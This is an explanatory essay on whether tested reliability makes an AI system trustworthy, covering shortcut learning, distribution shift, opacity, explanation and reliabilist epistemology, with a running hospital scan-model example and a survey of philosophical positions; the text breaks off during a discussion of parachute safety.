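# Reliability and trustworthiness in AI: when a well-tested model still needs an explanation

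## What reliability, trust and explanation mean

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems by two different standards, reliability and trustworthiness. A system is reliable if it gives correct or acceptable results often enough, which engineers usually measure with tests. It is trustworthy if it has the properties that make trust in it appropriate. Philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about how strongly good test results support the claim that a system is trustworthy. Some hold that tested reliability is enough. Others want to know why the system succeeds, and still others think that trust properly belongs to the people and institutions behind it.

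Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that read scans and flag patients at high risk. It tests them on 10,000 past cases whose outcomes it knows. Both give the same answer on every case and are right on 98% of them. Model A relies on signs of disease, while Model B relies on a small marker in the corner of the image that identifies the clinic that sent it. The marker works on the past cases because one clinic treated nearly all the sickest patients. Any score the hospital computed from these answers would be the same for both models.

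Then scans begin to arrive from a new clinic that uses a different marker. Model A performs about as well as before, but Model B flags nobody. If one in ten of the new patients is at high risk, Model B is still right 90% of the time, yet it misses every patient the hospital bought it to find. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue, like the marker, that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in all the cases where the model is used. The change from the old clinics to the new one is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use.

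### Reliability and predictability

A system is reliable only with respect to a range of cases. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a technical specification (TS 5723) from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a system's reliability as its ability to do its job without failing, over a stated period and "under given conditions". Those conditions include the surroundings, the stress on the system and its maintenance. The claim "Model B is 98% reliable" therefore needs to specify which cases it covers. Model B is 98% reliable over scans from the clinics that supplied the test cases, and the hospital has no figure for scans from elsewhere.

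The same caution applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting through other software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge who scores the results. It therefore recommends tying any reported incident rate to a particular version of the measurement.

People call a system predictable for at least three reasons. Its success rate may hold steady, say at about 98% from month to month. It may always give the same answer to the same input. Or someone may be able to foresee when it will fail. A system can have a steady success rate and repeatable answers even if nobody can foresee its failures. Model B would give the same wrong answer to the same scan every time, and its success rate would hold as long as the hospital's clinics stayed the same, but neither fact helps a doctor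 guess which 200 patients in 10,000 it has misjudged. For trust, the most important kind of predictability is being able to foresee what a system will do, including when it will fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several of these properties separately. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five scores 1, because its results are repeatable, while an agent that succeeds on three scores only 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability rose only slightly over two years while accuracy rose substantially. Rabanser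 and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the gap between gains in accuracy and reliability may be wider or narrower elsewhere.

Rabanser and colleagues assessed foresight from the agents' own statements of confidence, looking at both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on its successes than on its failures. A model that was right on 98% of the hospital's scans and reported 98% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the doctors tell which answers to doubt. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not noticeably on the general ones.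 They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on a model means acting on the expectation that it will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, most philosophers regard trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about whether that factor is goodwill, commitment or something else. One sign of trust is that checking stops, because past a certain point a person who monitors someone closely no longer trusts them. A doctor who rereads every scan that Model A flags relies on the model a little, but is further from trusting it than a doctor who acts on the flags without looking at the scans.

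Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing that someone trusts, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but would not have done so if they had known she was unqualified. The reverse happens when prejudice about gender or race leads people to disbelieve someone who is honest and competent. People can make both mistakes with models. A hospital impressed by the 98% may use Model B for its screening, and a doctor who has heard of failures at other hospitals may refuse to use Model A even though it is sound.

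Trust in an AI system is warranted when it rests on good reasons to think the system trustworthy for the task at hand. Defining warranted trust only as trust in a trustworthy system would leave out the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates justified trust, which can rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Patients of a false psychiatrist may have respectable evidence, such as an official post and a professional manner, and still trust the wrong person. A hospital that chose Model B on the basis of 10,000 cases was in roughly the same position. Its evidence was reasonable, but people dispute whether it was good enough.

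Standards bodies define trustworthiness much more broadly than reliability. ISO/IEC defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way", and its specification lists reliability as one of fifteen example characteristics, along with accountability, privacy, safety and transparency. Verifiability includes measurement and demonstration through objective evidence, so Model A would not qualify before anyone had tested or examined it, even if it worked. But a test record is also objective evidence, so the definition does not by itself require anyone to find out how a model reaches its answers.

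### Opacity and explanation

The hospital could choose Model B only because nobody there knew what it was responding to. Philosophers call this opacity, and *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the usual definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque to them if human nature, or whatever nature they have, makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, most of which involve computations too fast and complex for any person or group to follow in practice.

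This definition is strict because ignorance of one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. A model with one unexplained part is therefore classed with a model that nobody understands, although Humphreys leaves room for partial opacity. The definition is also relative to a person, so Model B may be opaque to the doctor but fairly clear to an engineer who has taken it apart. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagrees with accounts that always trace opacity to people's limitations, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other origins.

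A model can also become opaque again to a user who thought they understood it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where an updated model gives a different output for the same input and the user cannot tell why. Doctors learn over months where a model tends to go wrong. An update can make that knowledge outdated without anyone noticing, and the hospital's 98% figure applies only to the version it tested. Documentation is little help to a clinician who has no time to read it during acute care.

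An explanation reduces opacity, but people use the word for accounts of rather different things:

- An explanation of one output might be a copy of a patient's scan in which bright colour covers whatever raised Model B's score. The colour would sit on the clinic's marker.
- An explanation of the model's general workings would state that, across all scans, Model B gives the marker nearly all the weight.
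- An explanation of why the developers built and tested the model as they did might reveal that every scan came from the same few clinics and that nobody had tried the model anywhere else.

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, similarly distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which concern a particular decision, from process-based explanations, which concern how a system is governed across its design and deployment. Either kind could have warned the hospital about Model B, and explaining how the model was developed doesn't require looking inside it.

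All this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what produced the output. A paragraph about suspicious tissue printed beside one of Model B's flags would be plausible but false. It might do more harm than no explanation, because it could dispel a doctor's doubts about the flag.

A faithful explanation can be useful even when it doesn't change the model's accuracy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) describes a model that is right half the time, and an explanation that shows its mistakes follow a pattern. In a credit-scoring model, for instance, the mistakes might cluster in certain groups of applicants. The accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer now knows when to rely on the model. On this view, trust in a model's correctness depends less on its average accuracy than on whether the user can see the patterns that separate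 its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper notes that well-calibrated probabilities can have the same effect, so explanation is one of several ways to make a model predictable.

### Evidence and justification

Evidence about a model can be behavioural or structural. Behavioural evidence consists of the model's inputs and outputs, and includes every test score. Structural evidence concerns how the model computes its outputs: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), or its sensitivity to each part of the input. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, define behavioural evidence as anything that can be calculated from the joint distribution of the inputs X, the correct answers Y and the model's outputs f(X), on the kind of data available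 when the model is certified. Their main example of structural evidence is the gradient of the model's score with respect to its input, ∇ₓs(x), which measures how much the score would change if each input feature changed slightly.

Over the hospital's 10,000 cases, X, Y and f(X) are the same for both models, and so is anything calculated from them. The models' sensitivities differ, since only Model B's score responds to the marker. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar situation in the evaluation of language models. Two hypotheses about a system are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they predict the same distribution of observable results, but the paper stresses that this equivalence need not hold outside the evaluation.

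The two kinds of evidence overlap in practice. An engineer could paint out the marker on a hundred flagged scans, run Model B again and find that the flags disappear. That experiment uses only inputs and outputs, but it shows what the model depends on. The hospital's test lacked the cases that would have revealed this dependence, and structural evidence is one way to identify such cases.

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, has an older version of the same argument. In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Computational reliabilism extends the idea to beliefs that people form from a computer's results. Reliabilism is externalist because it lets justification depend on facts that the believer may have no access to. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on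 what is within the thinker's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives their best-known case, Laurence BonJour's Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think he is one. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, and BonJour judged the belief unjustified. Some externalists reply that it is justified, and others add an internal condition to reliability.

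The hospital is better placed than Norman because it can point to a record of 10,000 cases, which even an internalist could count as a reason. It is harder to decide what that record covers, and this raises a difficulty for reliabilists called the generality problem. *Reliabilist Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The process could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple in bright sunshine, and each description has its own success rate. Model B's answer for the first patient from the new clinic is ambiguous in the same way. It is an instance of Model B reading a scan, which went well 98% of the time, and also of Model B reading a scan from an unfamiliar clinic, for which there is no record. Some philosophers would also ask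 that the result be modally safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong.

When does a good test record justify trusting a model on cases the test did not include, and what could an explanation add to that record?

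## The view that tested reliability is enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argues that medicine should judge an opaque model mainly by its tested accuracy. He draws on the history of drugs that doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about seventy years before anyone discovered its mechanism. Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about why. Doctors had good reason to prescribe these drugs because patients who took them did better than those who did not, and a clinical trial can establish that without revealing the mechanism.

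London also thinks explanations can mislead doctors. Medicine's theories of disease are often incomplete, and a treatment that makes sense in theory may fail when tested. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. London argues that when causal knowledge is this uncertain, explaining good results can matter less than producing and checking them.

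If that is right, insisting on an explainable tool can harm patients. Suppose that out of every 100 high-risk patients, a simple scoring rule identifies 85 and an opaque model identifies 95, with no more false alarms. A hospital that chooses the rule gets a method its staff can follow but misses ten more patients. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, mentions tools that detect early suicidal thinking or tailor treatment for stubborn depression, which could improve care even if nobody knows exactly how they work. The argument applies only where the opaque tool is more accurate, which a hospital would have to establish case by case.

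The comparison with drugs also implies a high standard of evidence. A drug trial shows whether patients do better when doctors use the drug. The hospital's test of Model B on 10,000 past scans measured how often the model's answers matched known outcomes, but not whether patients would do better if doctors acted on them. Aspirin acts on human bodies, which are much alike everywhere, so a trial in one city is decent evidence about the next. A model, however, may respond to something like a clinic's marker, which changes from one building to another. This doesn't refute London, who asks for accuracy that people have verified, but models may need testing in more places than drugs do.

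### Computational reliabilism

In London's examples, doctors rely sensibly on things they cannot explain. Computational reliabilism is a theory of why such reliance can be justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations. They start from Humphreys's definition of opacity and interpret its "relevant elements" as the steps of a justification, so a process is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check every step. Someone who knew a processor's circuits could check every step of a program that prints "hello world", but for most scientific simulations no human could check every step. If justification required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the computation.

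Their formal statement adapts Goldman's process reliabilism. Let S be a person, p a claim about a simulation's results, t a time and m a reliable simulation:

If S comes to believe p at t because of m, then S is justified in believing p at t.

A single success doesn't make a process reliable. Goldman's comparison is with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek say the same of simulations. Let T mean that the next set of results is trustworthy, R that a reliable simulation produces it, and L that the first set came from an unreliable process that happened to get it right. Then:

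P(T | R) > P(T | L)

The formula only compares a process with an alternative, so it doesn't set a minimum reliability that a model must reach before a hospital should use it. A process that is right 60% of the time satisfies the formula if the alternative is right 50% of the time.

Durán and Formanek add a second step to Goldman's theory. A researcher can believe a result without having checked the computation, but if she says the simulation is reliable, she needs reasons to think that her ways of establishing this are reliable too. Norman the clairvoyant could not offer such reasons. Durán and Formanek mention a well-known model of how cities become segregated, which starts by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however carefully the researcher has checked everything else. Each method therefore needs support from another,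 and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

They name four sources of reliability, the strongest of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. The hospital's 98% comes from validation, so it is only part of one of the four sources.

Robustness analysis, the second source, checks whether models built in different ways agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues (2010) compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other whole populations linked by travel. Both put the peak of the epidemic at nearly the same time, which is a reason to believe that result. In the second simulation, the epidemic infected a larger share of the population, by 5% to 10%, and the researchers traced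 the difference to the assumption that people mix evenly. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share a flaw. Five neural networks with different designs might all learn the clinic's marker if the hospital trained them on the same set of old scans.

The third source is the record of past successes and failures with a technique, which programmers build up as they keep what works and drop what doesn't. The fourth is expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

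Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff who cannot follow its calculations are still justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable and there is evidence of these kinds that it is.

They also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. An explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second algorithm, which picks out the variables that seem to have mattered. A user who has no reason to trust the second algorithm has to take its output on faith too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which is about military systems, similarly warns that explanations solve nothing for people who have no grounds for trusting them.

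This is a good argument against treating every explanation as proof, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough for a doctor to read directly, such as a score that adds up five test results. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators. At one point they call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. The rest of their argument fits better with the weaker claim that a trustworthy explanation is one more piece of evidence about a model's reliability.

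Durán and Jongsma separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model calculates a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, for a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both doctors believe the result and are trying to be safe. Neither better test results nor an explanation of the risk score would settle their disagreement.

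### A criminality score that tests well

A theory that accepted any model with a high test score would be easy to discredit. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". As Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, recounts, they used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions and the rest of people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called the area under the ROC curve. That means that if someone drew one photograph at random from each group, the network would give the "criminal" one the higher score about 95% of the time. (The share of photographs it classified correctly is a different quantity, although Durán treats the two as the same.)

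As a check, Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on the same photographs with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán nevertheless says that nobody is justified in believing the network's verdicts. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their network to any theory or evidence about these. Durán now groups the indicators of reliability under three headings: technical performance, the use of relevant scientific knowledge, and examination by the scientific community. Computational reliabilism can therefore reject the face network, which does well only under the first. Durán also treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how the system would perform over an appropriate range of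 cases, and a score on one collection of photographs is limited evidence of that.

He contrasts the network with BenevolentAI, a system that helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The system drew on established relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then argued over whether baricitinib would weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes, and research on the drug continued, so people eventually had much more evidence to consider than the system's output.

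Durán rejects the face network because of what people know about the causes of crime. That knowledge is a kind of explanation, though it concerns crime and not the network's computations. Such background knowledge would be less useful to the hospital. No facial feature could settle whether someone is a criminal, so people can reject the face network without knowing which features it uses. But scans do contain signs of disease, and experts would find nothing odd about a model that reads them. Model B could therefore pass most of Durán's checks until someone tried it at another clinic or found out about the marker.

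### Getting what explanations are for by other means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether any technique has achieved it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. She thinks they should ask for those things directly, because interpretability may be only one way to get them.

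Suppose a bank worries that its lending model discriminates against women. It could compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances, look for past bias in the training data, and correct any gap it finds. None of this requires explaining how the model computes its scores. An explanation might even be less useful than these checks, since a model that gives no weight to sex can still discriminate through a related variable such as occupation.

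Krishnan's approach works well for the hospital, up to a point. The staff want a model that keeps working at new clinics, and they could check this by leaving all the scans from two or three clinics out of training and testing the model on them. But they would have to suspect that clinics mattered to think of this test. An explanation might have alerted them to the marker even without that suspicion. Some people also want the explanation itself. A loan applicant who asks why the bank rejected her will not be satisfied to hear that its error rates are equal.

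### Trust without explanation

Reliabilism is a theory about belief, and trust seems to involve more than believing that something works. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) asks whether what trust adds to belief requires an explanation. He accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require one, but says that these are the wrong kinds to have in AI. He concludes that explainability is unnecessary for any trust in AI that matters.

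Sam Baron set out the reasoning in a radio interview, *AI, reliability and trust* (Philosopher's Zone, 2025). His article sorts seven accounts of trust into strong and moderate. On the strong accounts, to trust someone is to expect them to act from goodwill or moral commitment. Trusting a friend in this way to look after your cat requires some understanding of why your friend does things. Trusting an AI system in this way would also require understanding why it acts, but Baron thinks such trust would be a mistake anyway, because today's systems do not have minds capable of goodwill.

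In one of the moderate accounts, a person gives a system discretionary authority, which is the power to decide something on their behalf, much as they might give a lawyer power of attorney. The person expects the system to work as its makers said it would. If it fails, the account holds, any moral blame belongs to the makers.

*Trust as an unquestioning attitude* (2022), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives an account of trust that can apply to objects as well as people. To trust something in Nguyen's sense is to rely on it and stop deliberating about whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts a rope puts her weight on it and thinks about the rock. This attitude is useful because people could get very little done if they kept questioning whether each thing they depend on will work, but it also leaves them vulnerable when their trust is misplaced.

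Baron argues that a good record can make this attitude reasonable. He imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and over time the owner discovers that it matches their tastes extremely well. Nobody can explain how it works, perhaps not even in principle. Baron thinks it is perfectly fine for the owner to rely on the device, and if so, it seems just as reasonable to stop questioning it. An explanation would make reliance easier but isn't strictly required. He adds that people already treat much of their technology this way, since few know how it works.

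I find the example persuasive about recipes, but it has features that many uses of AI lack.

The owner tastes every meal and notices any failure at once, and a bad meal does little harm. If the device recommended drug doses whose side effects took ten years to appear, a year of happy use would be weak evidence of its reliability. People who trust a system without question also tend to stop checking it, so they are slow to notice when it gets worse.

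Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, also hold that trusting something partly means not checking it. They argue that explanations do not add to a user's own trust in an AI system, but may add to the public's trust in the system and its user together. A patient might reasonably have more confidence in a doctor who can question a model's answers than in one who always accepts them.

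Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), and Ian Robertson replied to Fan in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025). According to Robertson, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have "a sound inductive basis", that is, good enough evidence from past performance. Fan holds that people cannot appropriately trust these systems because they are opaque. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

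Whether tested reliability is enough depends largely on whether opacity is a gap in what people know about a system or a defect in the system itself. A long and varied record can fill much of a gap in knowledge, so on that view opacity matters most when the record is short. If opacity is a defect, no record could make up for it, and the recipe device would still be unfit for trust after a century of excellent dinners, which is hard to believe.

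Fan's view still has some force, because the false psychiatrist's patients also had reasonable evidence and it misled them. Someone knows why a ladder holds and can say what would make it collapse, whereas the owner of the alien device knows only that it has worked so far. Baron can reply that this is a reason to want more evidence before trusting the device with unfamiliar tasks, and that an explanation is only one way to get that evidence.

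### AlphaFold2

Scientists already rely on at least one opaque system with a very good record. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 its developers entered it in CASP, a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers. AlphaFold2's predictions came close to the laboratory results for most proteins. It also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps biologists see where to be careful.

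*Of opaque oracles* (Ortmann 2025) uses AlphaFold2 to answer *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2024). Scientists usually cope with methods they don't understand by trusting colleagues who do, but Koskinen worries that nobody fully understands a deep neural network. Ortmann replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it if researchers have compellingly established its reliability for the given context and the people who tested it are trustworthy. Scientists then place their trust in the testers, whose methods others can examine.

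Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also disagrees with Koskinen and argues that scientists can take responsibility for what an opaque system does. Part of his case is that human minds are opaque too, yet researchers depend on their colleagues' judgement. The comparison helps answer anyone who demands complete transparency, but it is less helpful with a new kind of model, because people have long experience of how other people go wrong and no such experience with the model.

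AlphaFold2 is an unusually favourable case. Its makers had a large public archive of known structures to train it on, laboratories can check its predictions, and the test was blind. Even so, a good record at predicting the shapes of ordinary proteins doesn't show that it can predict how a single mutation will affect a protein's stability. Researchers have to test that separately.

### When evidence about the relevant context is missing

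Defenders of tested reliability assume that someone has collected enough evidence about how a system performs where people will use it. Baron says that a diagnostic system should be accurate over a wide variety of cases, and that its users should check whether it works as well for patients in Australia or Europe as for those in America. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* goes further and imagines an opaque military system that has worked as intended in every one of many tests under different conditions. It argues that such a system could earn at least three of four broad kinds of trust. That may well be true, but few armies could test a weapon under anything like the full range of conditions it would meet in a war.

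A system that performs well in one setting may perform poorly in another. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives two examples. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software had for it.

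Durán argues that people should suspend judgement when they have no record of how a system performs in a new setting. His example is a face-recognition system that works well until people start wearing masks. Its users need not declare it unreliable, since it may still work well on uncovered faces, but they should stop treating its answers about masked faces as justified until someone adapts the system or the masks come off. Likewise, the hospital should not yet believe either model's answers about patients from the new clinic, because it has no evidence that Model A or Model B works there.

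Even if the hospital suspends judgement, it must still decide how to care for its patients in the meantime. It could have doctors read the new scans as before, run both models in the background, and compare the results once it knows how the patients fared. This would take time, especially if high-risk patients are rare, and some decisions don't allow such a trial.

It also works only if someone notices that the situation has changed. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, a possibility nobody had thought to allow for. Durán admits that gaps like this are hard to address with technical methods, because they arise when people don't know what to look for. He proposes that people cross-check serious cases and debate the system's results. This relies on human judgement in situations the tests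 did not cover.

Durán and Formanek make a similar allowance for climate science, where data for validating simulations are scarce. They give expert knowledge a larger role there but do not accept weaker standards for the testing that is possible. Climate scientists are well placed to make such judgements because they know a great deal about the physics they put into their simulations. A doctor asked to vouch for Model B at the new clinic would have no comparable knowledge unless someone could tell her what the model responds to.

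## The view that trust requires knowing why a model succeeds

A doctor who doesn't know what Model B responds to can judge it only by its test record. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that such a record cannot by itself justify the belief that a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) is reliable. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, and that the models' recent successes in science are good evidence of this. He asks what justifies this reliance if the record is not enough.

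### What a test record leaves out

Duede calls an argument from past success alone "brute inductive". One version relies on the record of deep learning in general, but that record is of little use because nobody knows how many attempts to train a good model have failed. A more promising version relies on one model's record on data that its developers set aside during training and used to test the finished model. Duede accepts that this record is excellent if the model does well on a large test whose cases come from the same population as the training data.

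He gives two reasons why this still falls short. First, training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use, a problem researchers call underspecification. Second, there are so many kinds of unusual case that a test can include only a few of them. Suppose 50,000 oddities each appear in one scan in a million, so that together they affect 5% of scans. A test of 10,000 scans would contain about 500 odd ones and cover at most about 1% of the oddities.

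The point about unusual cases is weaker if the hospital cares only about average accuracy, because those 500 scans are a fair sample of all the unusual scans and the 98% already allows for them. Unusual scans matter more if the mix of patients changes, or if some mistakes are far more serious than others, because the test may have missed the worst ones. The hospital would then want to know which scans the model is likely to misread. Scientists who understand a model can often work this out from its assumptions, but Duede thinks they can rarely do so with a deep neural network, because it is opaque.

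### Instruments, simulations and experts

People rely on many other things without understanding how they work. Duede asks whether the same reasons justify relying on deep learning, and he starts with physical instruments. A Geiger counter holds an electric field across an inert gas. When a particle of radiation passes through, it knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a charge that the counter detects. If the voltage is high enough, the laws of physics ensure that this happens every time.

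Duede thinks people can be justified in relying on an instrument without knowing the physics behind it. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists defined pH. To be justified, they needed good reason to believe that some dependable physical process connected the instrument to what it measured, and they could find out when it worked by testing it carefully.

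A deep learning model, he says, has no such process behind it. A computer runs the model, but it only does arithmetic that a person could in principle do on paper. The output depends on the function the model learned, and no law of nature guarantees that this function matches the world.

This contrast is less clear than Duede suggests. Disease changes the scan, and the scan determines what Model A reports, so a causal path runs from the disease to the flag. Stability may be the more important difference, as it was with aspirin. Mercury expands the same way in every hospital, whereas Model B's marker correlates with disease only while the same clinics send the same sorts of patients.

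Duede next compares deep learning models with computer simulations. No formula gives the exact motion of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, so a computer has to approximate it numerically. Scientists don't check every calculation, but they know which equations the program is solving, why its approximations work and when they break down. Duede thinks this is enough to justify believing the results. Scientists know a deep learning model's arithmetic just as well, but they don't know what principles it implements, so they can't say when those principles would fail.

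Some researchers hope to find understandable principles inside trained networks. In 2022, Duede considered this hope unsupported because the methods then available mostly showed how a model responds to particular inputs rather than how it works in general.

Duede argues that trust in a model cannot be justified in the same way as trust in an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has published a peer-reviewed proof that the physicist cannot follow. The mathematician's reputation is a good reason for the belief only because it suggests that a sound proof exists, and other mathematicians can read the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Duede is willing to suppose that a model has reasons for its outputs, but nobody could examine those reasons, so the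 chain would never reach anyone who had checked them.

Duede accepts that opacity doesn't matter when people can check the output itself. If a network produced a mathematical proof, mathematicians could read the proof and ignore the network. His argument concerns outputs that people have to take as true because the model produced them, as the hospital would when the model flags a patient who has no symptoms yet.

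Duede suggests that people can justify relying on these models by studying them as scientists study nature, through observation and experiment. He regards this as a new kind of justification and leaves its details to future work. The engineer who paints out the marker and runs Model B again is doing such an experiment. The hospital would learn from it when to expect errors, though not everything about how Model B works.

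### Pritchard's argument from safety

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) grants that generative AI, which produces text or images on request, is generally reliable, meaning that its answers are very probably accurate. But he denies that this makes it trustworthy.

Pritchard first sets aside the kind of trust that people place in each other. It requires at least that an informant believes what they say. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. Pritchard thinks a chatbot has no beliefs at all, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. His main argument therefore concerns the trust people place in objects:

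1. It is appropriate to rely on a source of information only if its answers are modally safe, meaning that they could not easily have been wrong. A trustworthy source must therefore be safe.
2. A high success rate does not guarantee safety.
3. Generative AI is usually right, but it could easily give false answers.
4. Generative AI is therefore not a trustworthy source of information.
5. Knowledge also requires safety, so someone who believes a claim only because generative AI produced it does not know that the claim is true.

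To support the second step, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks nobody should trust it, because it could easily have failed even on the jumps when it opened.

In the other example, someone concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost. They are almost certainly right, but Pritchard says they don't know it, since the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

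### Whether safety is more than a high success rate

A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is far too unreliable for skydiving. If someone jumped with it 100 times without a reserve, there would be only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it would open every time. The example may therefore show only that we need a higher success rate when the stakes are high.

Pritchard replies that skydivers carry a reserve so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main parachute has a low success rate. But a reserve also improves the success rate. If each parachute opens 99% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail on one jump in 10,000.

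A fairer comparison would keep the failure rate the same. Suppose two parachutes each fail once in a million jumps, but one nearly jams every time while the other opens smoothly. Most people would sensibly choose the smooth one, because the near-jams suggest that cold, damp or wear could make failures more common. But if they knew for certain that both rates would stay at one in a million in all the conditions they would ever jump in, it is hard to see why they should still prefer the smooth one. On this view, near-failures are worrying because they are evidence of worse reliability to come.

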